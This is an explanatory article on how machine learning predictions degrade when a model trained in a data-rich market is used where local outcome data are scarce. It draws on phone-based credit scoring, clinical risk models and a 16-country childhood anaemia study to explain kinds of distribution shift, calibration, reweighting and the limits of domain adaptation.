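# Reliability of machine learning predictions in markets with little local data

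## What does it mean to use a model in a market its data barely cover?

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from known facts about a case. Machine learning models derive the estimate from past records whose outcomes are known, and many need thousands of them. Lenders use these models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, valuers to estimate a house's sale price, and health services to estimate who is likely to fall ill. Records with known outcomes are plentiful for some places and groups and scarce for others, so organizations often take a model from a place with many records and use it in a place with few.

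Phone-based lending shows how this happens. Banks and mobile-network operators in developing countries turn a customer's past phone transactions into a credit score and use it to grant small, short-term loans without collateral. In *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, a talk from IBM Research Africa, Speakman describes the difficulty of launching such a score in a new country, where the lender has no record of local borrowers who repaid or defaulted and does not know what local borrowers will look like in the data. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), an ethnography of credit scoring in Nairobi, reports that Speakman's team handled this in one East African country by using data from another country in the region where digital lending was already well developed. Credit bureaus could rarely have supplied the missing data,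 because their coverage is thin in most sub-Saharan markets (*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, 2026).

The source market is the place or group from which most of the training data come, in this case the country that supplied the data. The target market is the place or group in which the lender uses the predictions, in this case the new country. A market can be a region, a type of property or a group of customers, so the source and target may be in the same city.

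### Features, labels and the test score

A lender's training data form a large table with one row per loan. One Nairobi startup gave Mwesigwa and colleagues a Kenyan credit dataset with over 80,000 rows and more than 260 columns. Most columns in such a table hold features, which are facts the lender knows when it decides, such as how often the customer buys airtime. Another column holds the label, which records whether the customer later repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the model to make its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. A flexible model can also fit the quirks of its training rows, so developers hold back some rows and test the model on those.

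A good result on the held-back rows is evidence only about the source market, because those rows come from the same lender, the same country and usually the same months as the rest. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call testing on such rows internal validation and distinguish it from external validation, which tests a finished model on people from another place or a later period.

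One reason the internal score carries over badly is that it is an average over the source market's cases. If farmers make up 2% of the source borrowers and 60% of the target borrowers, a model's errors on farmers barely lower its test score but greatly reduce its accuracy in the target market. The score can also depend on patterns that exist only in the source market. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicted hip fractures from X-ray images and reached an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers compared patients matched on age, weight and similar traits, as well as scanner type and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill had therefore come from differences in patients' characteristics and in how the hospital handled them.

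### How two markets can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. To distinguish the kinds of shift, let X be the features of a case and Y its label, or outcome. P(X) is how common each combination of features is, and P(Y) is how common each outcome is. P(Y|X) is the chance of an outcome among cases with given features, which is what the model is trained to estimate. P(X|Y) is how common each combination of features is among cases with a given outcome.

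Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between the markets while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose developers train a model in a town of flats to predict heating bills from a home's size, age and insulation, and a utility then uses it in a town of detached houses. The mix of homes has changed, but any given home would cost the same to heat in either town. This change would not be a problem if the model had learned P(Y|X) correctly for every kind of home. But the training data included few detached houses, so the model's estimates for them are largely extrapolation.

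Under concept shift, P(Y|X) differs between markets, so cases that look alike in the data have different outcomes. A diner who leaves no tip is probably unhappy with the service if the restaurant is in New York, but probably content if it is in Tokyo. Formal definitions, such as the one in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), often hold P(X) fixed, though in real markets P(X) and P(Y|X) tend to change together. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common an outcome is, calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples. No method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between features and labels, because the source data don't reveal them.

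Label shift, which statisticians also call prior probability shift, means that P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same. Influenza causes the same cough and fever in July as in January, but fewer people have it in July. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's winter patients have influenza, and that among those with a cough and fever the share is 50%. In summer only 2% of all patients have it. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability for a patient with the same symptoms:

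odds in the target = odds in the source × (overall odds in the target ÷ overall odds in the source)

This patient's odds in winter are 1 to 1. The overall odds fall from 1 to 4 in winter to 1 to 49 in summer, so the patient's odds fall to 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. P(Y|X) has changed here too, but everyone's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of patients from most to least likely stays the same.

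Measurement shift arises when the same data field records something different in the two markets. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, describe it as a change in the measuring system, as when a hospital uses a different scanner. Ordinary tables suffer from it as well. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give the example of body weight, which one clinic reads off a scale and another asks the patient to state. They write the stated weight W as

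W = ψ + θX + ε

where X is the weight on the scale, ψ a constant error, θ the number of kilograms by which the stated weight rises for each extra kilogram on the scale, and ε random noise. If the error did not depend on weight, θ would be 1. Heavier people tend to understate more, which makes θ less than 1. To a model trained on scale readings the column now shows a lighter population, and "90 kg" stands for people who weigh more than that. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) appear to have moved although the patients are the same. In their simulations Luijken and colleagues found damage to probabilities and ranking alike, in some scenarios enough to make a model clinically useless. A more careful measurement in the target market can do harm too, simply because it differs from the one used in training.

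The distribution of labels, P(Y), can shift in the same way. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite default rates of up to 40% on Kenyan digital loans and a non-performing share above 68% at the Hustler Fund, a government lending scheme. The gap suggests that P(Y) differs widely within one country, though part of it may come from definitions, since "default" and "non-performing" need not count the same loans.

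For tabular data, the evidence suggests that users should expect changes in P(Y|X). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined naturally occurring shifts in five tabular datasets and found this kind the most prevalent, although machine learning research has concentrated on changes in P(X). Five datasets are a small sample, but there is a plausible reason for the result. People in different places mostly agree on what a photograph shows, but a table leaves out information that can vary from place to place, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) explains. For example, two borrowers with identical phone records may differ in whether they earn a salary or depend on harvests. If salaries are common in the source market and rare in the target market, the same phone record will correspond to a different risk of default.

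### Ranking well with the wrong probabilities

A model's predictions can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 10 in every 100 of them should default.

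The table below shows an invented lender's first 1,000 loans in a target market, which the model has sorted into four equal bands.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 250 | 2% | 5 | 10 | 4% |
| B | 250 | 4% | 10 | 20 | 8% |
| C | 250 | 8% | 20 | 40 | 16% |
| D (riskiest) | 250 | 16% | 40 | 80 | 32% |
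| All | 1,000 | 7.5% | 75 | 150 | 15% |

The bands are in the right order, but every predicted probability is half what it should be. If the bands in the source market were the same size and borrowers there defaulted exactly as predicted, the AUC would be 0.71, compared with 0.73 in the target market (counting ties within a band as half), so a lender that watched only the AUC would report a slight improvement.

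EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on more than 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. By the end of the period, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died. This shift happened over time rather than between places, but Van Calster and colleagues judge that calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is typically more fragile than ranking across places too. An internal test gives little warning of such an error because the model's average prediction will match the event rate in the population it was trained on.

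A user also cannot tell from the local event rate alone which way the predictions will err. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease developed on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of patients had it. If only the base rate had differed (pure label shift), the model's predicted risks would have been too low there. They were too high, so something else must also have differed.

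A model's ranking of people by risk holds up better than its predicted probabilities, but it can fail too. *eFall*, a score for the risk of falls, had an AUC of 0.825 among the older people whose data its developers used to build it. According to *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, its AUC was only 0.777 among working-age users of mental health services and 0.696 among people with learning disabilities. Rescaling the probabilities cannot correct the ranking. However, a lower AUC does not always mean a worse model, because borrowers or patients who are more alike are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, with about a third of the drop due to patients being more alike.

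### What each kind of decision needs

Some decisions depend only on how the model ranks cases. An aid agency that can visit only 250 households starts with those at highest risk, and a lender with money for 250 loans picks the safest applicants. In the table above, that lender would choose band A whether or not the predicted probabilities were right.

Prices and reserves depend on the probabilities themselves. Suppose that each loan is for $100 and that defaulters pay back nothing. The lender in the table would set aside $7,500 for losses but lose $15,000. If it trusted the prediction for band D, it would charge 19% to break even, but it would need to charge 47%.

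A cut-off rule such as "lend to everyone with a risk below 10%" relies on calibration, although it looks like a ranking decision. In the table, this rule accepts everyone in band C, where the true risk is 16%. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give a medical example from an external validation on two million British patients. Two models of cardiovascular risk ranked the patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

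### Why thin local data are a separate problem

Everything in the table above was visible because the lender had 1,000 finished loans. A lender that has just arrived does not. Thin local data means too few records with known outcomes from the target market to train or check a model precisely. (A "thin file" is something else: a single person's lack of credit history.)

Distribution shift makes the model's predictions wrong, and having little local data makes the errors hard to detect and fix. Either problem can occur without the other. A lender with 50,000 finished loans in a country very different from the source market will notice the mismatch and can train a new model. If the country is just like the source market but the lender has only 40 loans there, the model is good, but the lender has too little data to prove it.

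Suppose the lender in the table had only 40 finished loans, spread evenly over the bands. The model predicts three defaults among them, but the true rate implies six. There would still be three or fewer defaults about 12% of the time by chance, and the model would then look sound or even cautious. If six borrowers did default, the lender still could not be sure the model was wrong, because six or more would default about 7% of the time even if it were correct. Van Calster and colleagues cite rule-of-thumb minimums of 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome for an external validation. At a default rate of 15%, the lender would need more than 1,300 loans to observe 200 defaults, and would have to wait for all those loans to fall due.

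Repairing the model requires even more local data. Six defaults might justify cautiously raising every predicted risk, but they cannot show which of 260 features has a different meaning in the target market. The source data help little with this, however many rows they have, because they contain no information about how the target market differs.

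## Why do predictions go wrong in such a market?

A hypothetical lender illustrates most of the ways a model fails in a new market. In its source market, 90% of borrowers earn a salary and 10% are traders. Salaried borrowers default on 5% of loans and traders on 20%, so 6.5% of all loans default. The lender then opens in a target market where 20% of borrowers are salaried and 80% are traders.

If each kind of borrower defaults at the same rate as in the source market, the target market's default rate will be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. This is covariate shift, because only the mix of borrowers has changed. If local traders default at 30% instead of 20%, the overall rate will be 25%, and the lender faces concept shift as well.

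A model's predictions here depend on the information it uses. The table compares three models trained on the source market. The first predicts the source average for every borrower. The second uses whether the borrower receives a regular monthly deposit, as 80% of salaried borrowers and 20% of traders do. The third uses occupation itself.

| | Salaried | Traders | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|
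| Model with no borrower information | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Model with the deposit column | 6.2% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Model with occupation | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Actual rate, if like borrowers behave alike | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Actual rate, if local traders are riskier | 5% | 30% | 25% |

All three models are perfectly calibrated in the source market, where each predicts 6.5% on average. In the target market, only the model that includes occupation predicts the correct average, and only if local traders behave like traders in the source market.

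The deposit column shows how much a fact missing from the table can matter. Among source borrowers with a regular deposit, 5.4% default. In the target market, 12.5% of such borrowers default even if traders and salaried workers behave exactly as before, because half of the people with regular deposits there are traders. The lender's data would show concept shift, although only the mix of occupations has changed.

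### Reweighting the source records

The standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to source records that resemble the target market. Let p(x) be the share of cases with features x, and error(x) the model's average error on those cases. The model's average error in the target market is

target error = Σ p_target(x) × error(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_source(x) gives

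target error = Σ p_source(x) × [p_target(x) ÷ p_source(x)] × error(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source market in which each record has weight w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x), called the importance weight. A developer can compute this weight without any local outcomes and then train the model to minimize the weighted error.

In the example, a salaried borrower gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a trader gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted default rate in the source data is 17%, so the model with no borrower information would now predict 17% for everyone, which is the correct average under covariate shift. The model with occupation would not change, because it already has the right rate for each group. Weighting mainly helps models that are too simple to fit every group at once. The lender also needs the right variable in its data. If it computed the weights from deposits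 alone, the weighted default rate would be only 8.3%.

Weighting has a cost in precision. If each outcome varies by the same amount, with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² ÷ (Σw)², while a plain average of n records has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted sample:

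effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

A sample of 1,000 source records contains 900 salaried borrowers and 100 traders. Their weights add up to 1,000 and their squared weights to about 6,444, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/6,444, or about 155. The estimated default rate now depends mostly on the 100 traders, and its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,000 local loans.

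The loss grows quickly as overlap shrinks. If traders made up 1% of the source market, each would get a weight of 80, and 1,000 records would be as informative as about 16. If the source market had no traders, the weight would be 0.8/0, which is undefined. A program that reweighted only the salaried borrowers would then predict a default rate of 5%.

Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, give two assumptions behind this kind of correction: every kind of case in the target market also occurs in the source market, and the rule linking features to labels is the same in both. Concept shift breaks the second assumption. Each source trader counts eight times in the weighted sample but still defaults at the source rate of 20%. If local traders default at 30%, the weighted model predicts an overall default rate of 17%, while the true rate is 25%. Adding a million source records would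 make the 17% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

### Why unlabelled local data cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose the lender collects 10,000 local applications before it grants any loans. It would learn that 80% of applicants are traders, but not whether those traders will default at 20% or at 30%. The applications would be the same in either case, and so would anything the lender computes from them, including the importance weights, the model's predictions and any measure of how unusual the applicants are. To estimate the default rate, the lender needs local outcomes or outside knowledge, such as another lender's loss rates.

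Measurement shift can stay hidden in the same way, as happened with a field in mobile-money data from Pakistan.

### A bound on the error in the target market

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how large the error of a source-trained model can be in a target market. Their result applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as "this borrower will default", and to a fixed class of rules from which the developer picks one. With high probability,

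target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The source error is how often a rule is wrong in the source market. For example, the rule "everyone repays" is wrong for 6.5% of source borrowers.

The divergence measures how much the two markets differ in ways that rules of the chosen class can detect. Any two rules disagree on some share of cases in each market, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares across all pairs of rules in the class. In the lending example, two rules that differ only on salaried borrowers disagree on 90% of source cases and 20% of target cases, which gives a divergence of 1.4 and adds 0.7 to the bound. Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues train a second model to tell source records from target records, and the more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence.

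The sampling term allows for having only a finite number of unlabelled records, m, from each market. It equals

4 × √[(2d × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m]

where d measures how flexible the class of rules is and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The term shrinks as m grows, and it is larger for more flexible models.

The last quantity, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves in the two markets. If λ is large, no rule works well in both, so training on source data cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the target. In the example, the best single rule for both markets is "everyone repays". Its error is 6.5% in the source market and 17% in the target, so λ is the sum, 23.5%.

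Even without the sampling term, these add up to 6.5% + 70% + 23.5% = 100%. The bound therefore allows the rule to be wrong about every borrower in the target market, when it would actually be wrong about 17% of them. The bound is too loose to use as a forecast, but it shows what has to be small for a transfer to be safe, and that one of those quantities, λ, cannot be computed without target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect the labelling rules to differ little in practice. Their examples include spam filters and the sentiment of texts, where people in both markets mostly agree on the right label. A lender has less reason to expect this, since traders in two countries need not repay at the same rate.

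### What no method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better method could do without some of these conditions, using three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for successful learning. If the developer has no labels from the target market, covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough, whatever method the developer uses.

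The proof relies on pairs of target markets that look identical without labels. In one construction, the source cases lie at odd-numbered points on a line and the target cases at the even-numbered points between them. The source cases are all labelled 0, while the target cases could be all 0 or all 1. Both possibilities are consistent with covariate shift, because no point occurs in both markets and so no identical cases have different labels. The divergence between the source and target markets is also tiny. Yet any prediction that is right in one version of the target market is wrong in the other. For every method, there is therefore a target market in which it gets at least half of the cases wrong at least half the time.

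The difficulty behind this artificial construction is common. In a credit table with 260 columns, hardly any two borrowers have the same values in every column. That leaves almost no exact matches for testing the statement "like cases have like outcomes", so the statement needs a further assumption about which differences between borrowers don't matter.

Reweighting can also make a good model worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example that is easily adapted to lending. Suppose borrowers in the source market have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and all repay except those scoring between 85 and 95. The lender must choose a single cut-off and lend to everyone below it. The best cut-off is 85, which is wrong only about the 5% of borrowers above 95. In the target market, everyone scores above 95.

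If those borrowers repay, as they do in the source market, the original cut-off wrongly refuses all of them, while a reweighted model moves the cut-off to 100 and is always right. If they default, the original model is always right and the reweighted model always wrong. The lender's data are the same in both cases until the first loan falls due.

These results describe the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't imply that transfer usually fails. Unlabelled local data can still be of some use. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* describes settings where such data provably reduce the number of source labels needed, though the total number of records required can grow without limit as the range of possible cases grows.

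### How much local outcomes are worth

Local outcomes remove the ambiguity, so the question becomes how many of them a large source dataset can replace. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, answer it for yes-or-no predictions, mostly under the assumption that the same rule is best in both markets. They compare how much worse a rule is than the best available rule in each market, which they call its excess error. The transfer exponent, ρ, is the smallest number for which every rule in the class satisfies

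(excess error in target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error in source)

for some constant C. With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a rule within 1 percentage point of the best in the source market is also within 1 point in the target. With ρ = 2, it may be 10 points worse than the best in the target, because 0.1² = 0.01.

If the labels are equally noisy in both markets, n source records provide about as much information as n^(1/ρ) local records, ignoring constants. A million source records are equivalent to a million local records if ρ is 1, 1,000 if ρ is 2, and 100 if ρ is 3. If ρ is 3, a lender with several hundred finished local loans can learn more from them than from the source data.

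Hanneke and Kpotufe also found that the best achievable rate of improvement is the same as if the developer had ignored whichever dataset was less informative. This is because adding the smaller of two effective samples to the larger can at most double the total, which changes the error by a constant factor. In practice, it is hard to know which dataset to trust because ρ is unknown. Their solution rules out any rule that the local data show to be clearly worse than the best local rule, then selects the remaining rule that does best on the source data. It comes close to the best possible rate without an estimate of ρ, though they describe their procedures as theoretical.

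How useful another market's data is also depends on the direction of transfer. In the lending example, 1,000 records from the trader-heavy market would be as useful in the salaried market as about 246 of its own records, while 1,000 records going the other way would be as useful as 155. A single measure of distance between the two markets would not capture this difference.

If the best rule differs between the source market and the local one, more source data cannot remove the resulting error. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%. Traders in the source data default at a rate of 20%, so the lender approves local traders. If local traders actually default at 30%, it should refuse them. With a limit of 40%, approving them would be right at either rate, but the lender's prices and reserves would still be wrong because it based them on the 20% rate.

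### Which shift dominates in practice

Liu and colleagues found that the most prevalent kind of shift in tabular data is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Their set of tests, WhyShift, originally covered five datasets. The August 2025 version covers eight and compares 45 training methods on 172 pairs of source and target populations, in 90,000 configurations, with the same finding.

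For each pair, the 2023 version splits the accuracy loss of the best-tuned XGBoost model, a widely used type, into a part due to a different mix of cases and a part due to different outcomes for similar cases. The table gives some of the results, which show how large these effects can be.

| Prediction task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to different outcomes for like cases |
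|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs in which performance fell by more than 8 points. In one passage, they attribute the fall mainly to changes in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, in 80% of these pairs. In another, they say such changes caused over half of the fall in 87.2% of them.

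*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes the method used to make this split. Outcomes for similar cases can be compared only if both markets have such cases, so the method builds an artificial shared population from the kinds of case that are reasonably common in both. It then measures how the model's error changes in three steps: from the source population to the shared one, from source outcomes to target outcomes within the shared population, and from the shared population to the target one.

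The rule "everyone repays" has an error of 6.5% in the source market and 25% in the target market, where traders default at 30%. The method compares the two markets on a shared population of about 65% salaried workers and 35% traders, where the error is 10.3% with source outcomes and 13.8% with target outcomes. It therefore attributes 3.5 points of the 18.5-point increase to the traders' different behaviour. Holding the target mix fixed would attribute 8 points to it, because the error on that mix is 17% with source outcomes and 25% with target outcomes. The percentages in the table depend on the choice of shared population, so they are better read as rough proportions than exact measurements.

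When Liu and colleagues added a language feature to the California income model, its loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Part of the apparent difference in how features relate to income was therefore a difference in language, which the original model lacked, just as the model in the lending example lacked occupation.

Changes in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, also make a source-market test a poor way to choose between models. Across many models tested on the move from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy in the source explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in the target. It explained 84% when Liu and colleagues artificially changed only the age mix within California.

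Robust training methods did no better than ordinary training in the August 2025 version of WhyShift. Many of these methods use distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well in the worst case within a set of possible shifts instead of on the source average. In that study, the type of model and the way developers tuned it mattered more than the set of shifts the method guarded against. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides by Namkoong, one of the study's researchers, suggests that this is because the worst cases these methods prepare for don't match real target populations. A lender's robust model might concentrate on the salaried borrowers who are hardest to predict and learn nothing more about traders.

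Most of the WhyShift data are American, and in the 2023 version only the taxi data include a city outside the United States and its territories. The US census datasets use the same questions and definitions everywhere, but a lender moving between countries cannot assume that consistency. The study is good evidence that P(Y|X) often changes even under these favourable conditions, but it cannot show how large the change will be between two countries in Africa or Asia.

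### Extrapolation beyond the training range

A model produces a prediction even for cases unlike any in its training data, and that prediction depends largely on the type of model. Suppose that loans in the source market range from $50 to $150, and the default rate rises steadily from 4% for the smallest loans to 8% for the largest. Traders in the target market want $400 to buy stock. A straight-line model continues the trend and predicts an 18% default rate. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and gives each group its average, puts the $400 loan with the largest loans in its training data and predicts about 8%. The two models could be almost equally accurate in the source market, and data from that market can't show which is right about a $400 loan.

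Extrapolation can work if the model has the right form. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe two populations that share no cases but differ only in scale, so the same straight boundary separates the two outcomes in both. Source data are as useful as target data in this example. Importance weighting would fail there because it needs overlap. But a lender rarely knows that a trend continues in a straight line, and checking this requires outcomes from the new range.

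Checking each column separately can miss combinations of values that are absent from the source data. For example, the data might include traders and $400 loans but no trader who borrowed $400. The more columns a model uses, the more such combinations are missing.

The method used in WhyShift measures this loss in its final step, which compares performance on the shared population with performance on the target. Namkoong reports a test in which a model was trained to predict employment using data on people aged 25 or under, then applied to the general population. The method attributed the drop in performance to new kinds of case, such as older people. Reweighting the young people's records could not have made up for the missing data on older people.

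### Outcomes missing because of past decisions

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Labels that exist only for cases approved by an earlier decision are called selective labels. A model trained on them estimates P(Y|X, approved), the chance of default among approved applicants with given features. This equals P(Y|X), the chance among all applicants with those features, only if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would default at the same rate.

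The 20% default rate for traders in the source market may reflect how loan officers selected borrowers. Suppose half of all trader applicants have an established stall and default at 20%, while the other half have just started and would default at 40%. Loan officers in the source market visited each trader and approved only those with an established stall, but they never recorded what they saw, so the data show only that traders default at 20%. In the target market, the lender drops the visits and approves traders by phone. Its borrowers include both halves, and they default at 30%.

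In this version of the example, traders in the two markets are identical. The apparent concept shift comes from the loan officers' earlier decisions, and collecting more source records under the same policy would repeat the error. If the officers had recorded the state of the stall, the lender could at least see that its data contained no new traders, and the problem would then be a lack of overlap.

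Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that learning across markets is closely related to sample selection bias, which economists have studied since the 1970s. Selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for some applicants, also make the model's error hard to estimate, because the training data contain the least information about the applicants whose outcomes are missing.

### When a model's decisions change later data

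Once the lender uses the model to decide whom to approve, it collects new labels only for the applicants it approves. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. The model that includes occupation predicts 20% for traders, so out of 1,000 local applicants the lender approves only the 200 who are salaried. About 10 of them default, as predicted. The local results look excellent, but the next training set contains no local traders.

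If local traders would have defaulted at a rate of only 10%, the lender is turning away 800 good customers and will never learn this from its data. An error in the other direction is easier to discover. If the predicted risk is below the lender's 25% limit, the lender approves the traders, and if 240 of the 800 default, it loses money but soon learns that their risk is 30%. Predictions that are too pessimistic can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence against them.

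Decisions based on predictions can also change the outcomes. A lender that charges traders more because of their predicted risk raises their repayments, which may cause some of them to default. The higher charges may also drive away the safest traders, who can borrow elsewhere, leaving a riskier group than the original applicants.

Poor predictions can shrink a group's share of the data even without a formal refusal. Namkoong uses the example of a service that suggests how to complete a user's text. If it works badly for a minority and they stop using it, the next version has even less of their data to learn from. Robust training limited the growing gap between groups in that research, unlike in most of the WhyShift tests. A plausible reason is that developers can describe a change in the shares of known groups in advance, whereas a lender new to a country usually cannot say how traders'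 behaviour there will differ.

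## How much accuracy is lost when a model crosses a border?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's predictive skill. They depend on the outcome being predicted, the two countries, and what the model's score is compared with. The comparison matters because a drop from the model's home score can mean either that the model transfers badly or that the target market is hard for any model to predict. A study of childhood anaemia in 16 countries helps separate these explanations because it tested the same types of model at home and abroad.

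### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) used household survey data to predict which children have anaemia. Their data cover 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which put standard questionnaires to households in many countries. They counted a child as anaemic if its haemoglobin, adjusted for altitude, was below 11 grams per decilitre. The features include the child's age, height, weight and recent illnesses, the mother's education, and the household's wealth and altitude.

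The researchers compared four models. Logistic regression predicts from a weighted sum of the features. XGBoost and LightGBM combine many decision trees. TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, predicts from a set of labelled examples without retraining.

Within countries, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. The abstract gives the lower end as 0.59, but the results include 0.529 for logistic regression in Liberia. The researchers then held out each country in turn and trained on the other 15. They report AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for these imported models, with most countries between 0.62 and 0.66, but their full table ranges from 0.495 (logistic regression in Bolivia) to 0.701 (XGBoost in Guatemala). The table below shows some of the results.

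| Country | Logistic regression, trained locally | Logistic regression, imported | TabPFN, trained locally | TabPFN, imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0.721 | 0.634 | 0.757 | 0.650 |
| Bolivia | 0.677 | 0.495 | 0.712 | 0.638 |
| Gabon | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.608 |
| Ghana | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.593 |
| Guatemala | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.690 |
| Liberia | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
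| Average of all 16 | 0.664 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 0.630 |

The average loss is modest, but the models had only modest skill to begin with. If skill is measured as AUC above 0.5, the level of random guessing, logistic regression lost about a fifth of its skill in countries outside its training data, and TabPFN lost about 30%. TabPFN had the best average AUC within its training countries, but logistic regression had the highest AUC in 10 of the 16 held-out countries, plausibly because a more flexible model also learns more of the patterns specific to its training countries.

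Logistic regression, the simplest model, did no better than guessing in Bolivia, which is a reason to be wary of relying on it. The researchers did not explain why. Many Bolivians live at very high altitudes, and altitude was one of the strongest features, so the model may have extended a straight-line trend far beyond the range where it held. Every Bolivian record also lacked at least one feature, which the researchers filled in with a typical value from the training countries.

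Brima and colleagues conclude that the target country mattered more than the type of model. In 13 of the 16 held-out countries, the four models' AUCs were within 0.04 of one another, while TabPFN's AUC alone varied by 0.105 between Liberia and Guatemala. The models differed much more in the other three countries, Gambia, Ghana and Bolivia, so the conclusion is only a general tendency. The country probably mattered more because the survey data lack information that any model would need to rank children well. In Liberia and Sierra Leone, malaria and inherited blood disorders cause part of the anaemia, and the survey features do not capture either directly.

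The researchers also trained models on a single country and tested them on each of the others, for 240 pairs of source and target countries. Most AUCs fell between 0.55 and 0.72, but some with logistic regression were as low as about 0.40. An AUC below 0.5 means that healthy children tend to score above anaemic ones, which is worse than ranking them at random. Training on pooled data from 15 countries was safer than training on data from one.

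A model could also transfer well from one country to another but badly in the opposite direction. Models trained on data from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia transferred well, while those trained on data from Armenia and Jordan transferred poorly. Brima and colleagues attribute this to how varied the causes of anaemia are in each country. Where poor diet, infection and poverty all contribute, the data contain patterns that matter elsewhere, and data from a more uniform country contain fewer of them. They also mention sample size, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Jordan's sample of 4,209 children was nearly twice Bolivia's 2,233.

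Some of the loss may have causes other than the border. The surveys took place between 2008 and 2024, so many pairs are also years apart. More than half of the original 152,230 records had no anaemia result, and the tested children may differ from untested children in ways that vary by country.

In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated scarce local data by training each model on data from 1% to 20% of a country's children and testing it on the rest. TabPFN had the highest AUC when there were fewer than about 200 local records. At the smallest sample sizes, its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than logistic regression's in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia. Its advantage over the tree models shrank as the number of records grew. All the training data were local, so the experiment does not show how much a few local records would improve a model trained abroad.

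TabPFN also had the best-calibrated probabilities. They differed from observed frequencies by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for LightGBM. These figures also come from tests within each country, so they don't measure calibration when a model trained in one country is used in another.

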